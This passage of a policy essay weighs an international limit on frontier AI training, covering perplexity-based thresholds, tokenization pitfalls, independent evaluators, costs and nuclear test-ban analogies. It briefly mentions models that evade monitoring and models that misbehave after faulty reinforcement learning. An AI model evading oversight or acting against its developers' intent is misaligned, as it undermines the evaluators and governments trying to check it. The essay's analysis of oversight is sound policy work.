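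If competition is the main obstacle, a rule that bound every serious rival could win developers' support without giving them anything in return. The weapons laboratories needed a substitute for testing because they valued the tests themselves, but some AI developers may value their next training run mainly because a rival is preparing one. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

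But competition may not be the whole explanation. Developers also expect better models to earn more money and to produce scientific and medical benefits. A company that wants these things would have reasons to resist a binding limit even if all its rivals accepted it. Developers' responses to a bill with definite limits and penalties will be more informative than their essays about what such a bill should contain.

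### Measuring how capable a model is

A shared limit has to be measured the same way by everyone, and by early December OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about which measure to use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) recommended perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model divides text into pieces called tokens and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower values of either mean better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

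Pachocki expects new and possibly transformative abilities to appear when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they would help competitors judge its progress.

A post on the forum LessWrong by Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised a difficulty with comparing companies by their models' loss per token. Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers this figure. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides it into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their average losses are 0.75 and 0.60, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Dividing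 the total loss by the number of characters would remove this discrepancy.

In 1960, American and Soviet negotiators disagreed about which tests a seismic limit would ban. An AI agreement would similarly need to specify the text, the units and the method of calculation before anyone could know which models it restricted.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had more fundamental objections. On 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's loss figures, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against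 o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thought developers could easily manipulate the measure, for example by changing the training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to make models behave in ways their developers did not intend. Anthropic had evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks had contributed to some recent incidents.

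These objections are sound, even though Anthropic had an interest in making them because a careless comparison of perplexity per token would make its models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. Latter's theory of muffled explosions was also convenient for opponents of a test ban, and it turned out to be largely correct. Unlike many of those opponents, Kaplan suggested ways to make the proposal work. He wanted to add measurements of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

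### Who would check the developers

An agreement should not rely on a company to measure its own models and interpret the results. Eisenhower needed Killian's committee for a second opinion on the laboratories' advice, and an AI agreement needs a similar body that can examine unreleased models and company records.

Evaluators have begun to gain this kind of access. In October 2026 Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei wants legislation to make embedded evaluators a general requirement. This would matter because a company can withdraw access it granted voluntarily.

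Anthropic compared the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners have legal authority and do not need the bank's permission. JASON did not depend on the laboratories for its work either. To be similarly independent, AI evaluators would need public funding, a legal right of entry and permission to publish unfavourable conclusions.

Rival AI developers could also check one another's claims, as Livermore and Los Alamos check each other's warheads. They may be good at finding weaknesses, but they would also benefit from delaying a competitor. Their findings would be useful as long as an independent organisation made the final judgement.

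### The price

Stockpile Stewardship was affordable partly because it cost about as much as the testing programme it replaced, which Congress was already funding. In AI, investors and customers pay for most of the research. A government that wanted to replace that research with safety work on the same scale would have to provide nearly all the money itself.

OpenAI's 2025 finances suggest a minimum for what it would cost to match a leading developer's research budget. According to The Information, the company spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year, about one and a half times its revenue of $4.3 billion. That is a rate of $13.4 billion a year. The industry has grown a great deal since, so the cost would probably be much higher now.

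The original plan for Stockpile Stewardship, $4 billion to $5 billion a year in 1993, would cost about $9 billion to $11 billion a year in today's prices. The table compares it with several possible payments to AI developers. The last row uses invented figures for a smaller programme.

| Programme | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Stockpile Stewardship as planned, all three laboratories | $9–11 billion |
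| Matching OpenAI's research spending at its 2025 rate | $13.4 billion |
| Matching four developers of that size | $54 billion |
| All US nuclear weapons activities, 2027 request | $27.4 billion |
| 3,000 AI researchers at $1 million each, plus $2 billion for computing | $5 billion |

Even at 2025 prices, replacing the research budgets of four developers would cost about twice as much as the whole American nuclear weapons programme. Keeping a few thousand researchers and giving them enough computing power for safety work would be much cheaper. A government could therefore afford to preserve expertise without keeping the companies at their existing scale.

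Research spending is also only part of what the companies would lose. OpenAI could spend more on research than it earned because investors expected much larger profits later. Karpf cites a report that Anthropic was telling investors of a potential market worth more than $30 trillion. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market. If an agreement reduced that value by 10%, shareholders would lose $175 billion, more than six times the 2027 budget request for nuclear weapons.

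No plausible research grant could compensate for a loss of that size. The weapons laboratories had no shareholders who expected to profit from new warheads. Many AI researchers might welcome the kind of difficult research that attracted Hecker to Stockpile Stewardship, but it would give their employers' investors much less of what they want.

Governments might not have to compensate those investors in full. They often restrict dangerous products without paying companies for all the profits they expected. Developers would still earn money from selling existing models, and they would lose less by holding back if the rule also applied to their rivals. A levy on those sales could fund part of the safety research, although the programme would then depend on the industry's commercial success.

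Public money would be most useful for work that companies have little reason to fund adequately, such as verification methods their competitors could also use. It could also support researchers who would otherwise move to a developer outside the agreement. Whether companies accepted the limit would still depend mainly on law, equal treatment of rivals and a credible way to raise the limit when doing so became safe.

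### What the money might preserve

Paying the developers could make them more powerful. They would gain another source of income, and politicians might come to see their research centres as local employers that need protection.

The leading AI companies are already rich, so a modest research contract might add little to their influence. The greater danger is that a government would give them control of the only facilities and experts able to judge whether the limit was working. The government could avoid this by funding universities, public laboratories and independent evaluators and giving them access to the same models. This would be harder than giving all the money to the companies, which have most of the experience with frontier models, but it would leave the government with other sources of advice.

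Paying developers could also preserve their ability to break the agreement. Stockpile Stewardship preserved the skills to design new warheads, and an AI programme that kept a developer's training team and largest computers together would do much the same. Finke warns that if developers expected a limit to expire, they could spend the years before then preparing to train larger models. Carter's proposed three-year test ban had a similar weakness.

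Governments may want to keep some of this ability, because a country would be more willing to accept limits if it could respond when another country refused to join or broke the rules. Governments can still choose which resources to keep ready. Safety researchers could work on existing models with limited computing power while inspectors monitored large chip clusters. Finke mentions proposals under which countries would collectively hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could shut it down, but assumes that governments may not be able to do this when an agreement begins.

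Such controls cannot erase what people know. An engineer who studies the safety of a large model may also learn how to train a better one. Paying that engineer to work under supervision still seems safer than leaving them with a job offer only from a developer outside the agreement. There is less reason to pay staff whose only task would be to keep a prohibited training programme ready to restart.

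A third objection is that the programme might continue after the agreement ended. Stockpile Stewardship outlasted the treaty's defeat, but it also helped sustain the moratorium. AI safety research and independent evaluation could be just as valuable if an agreement failed, because developers would be training more powerful models with fewer restrictions.

However, the nuclear weapons budget later grew mainly for other purposes. An AI programme could change similarly if computing facilities built for safety research became available for commercial training. Governments could reduce this risk by owning the facilities, publishing how researchers used them and requiring a new vote to change the facilities' purpose. They could also fund the evaluators separately, so that outside checks on a developer's models would continue even if the developer refused to cooperate.
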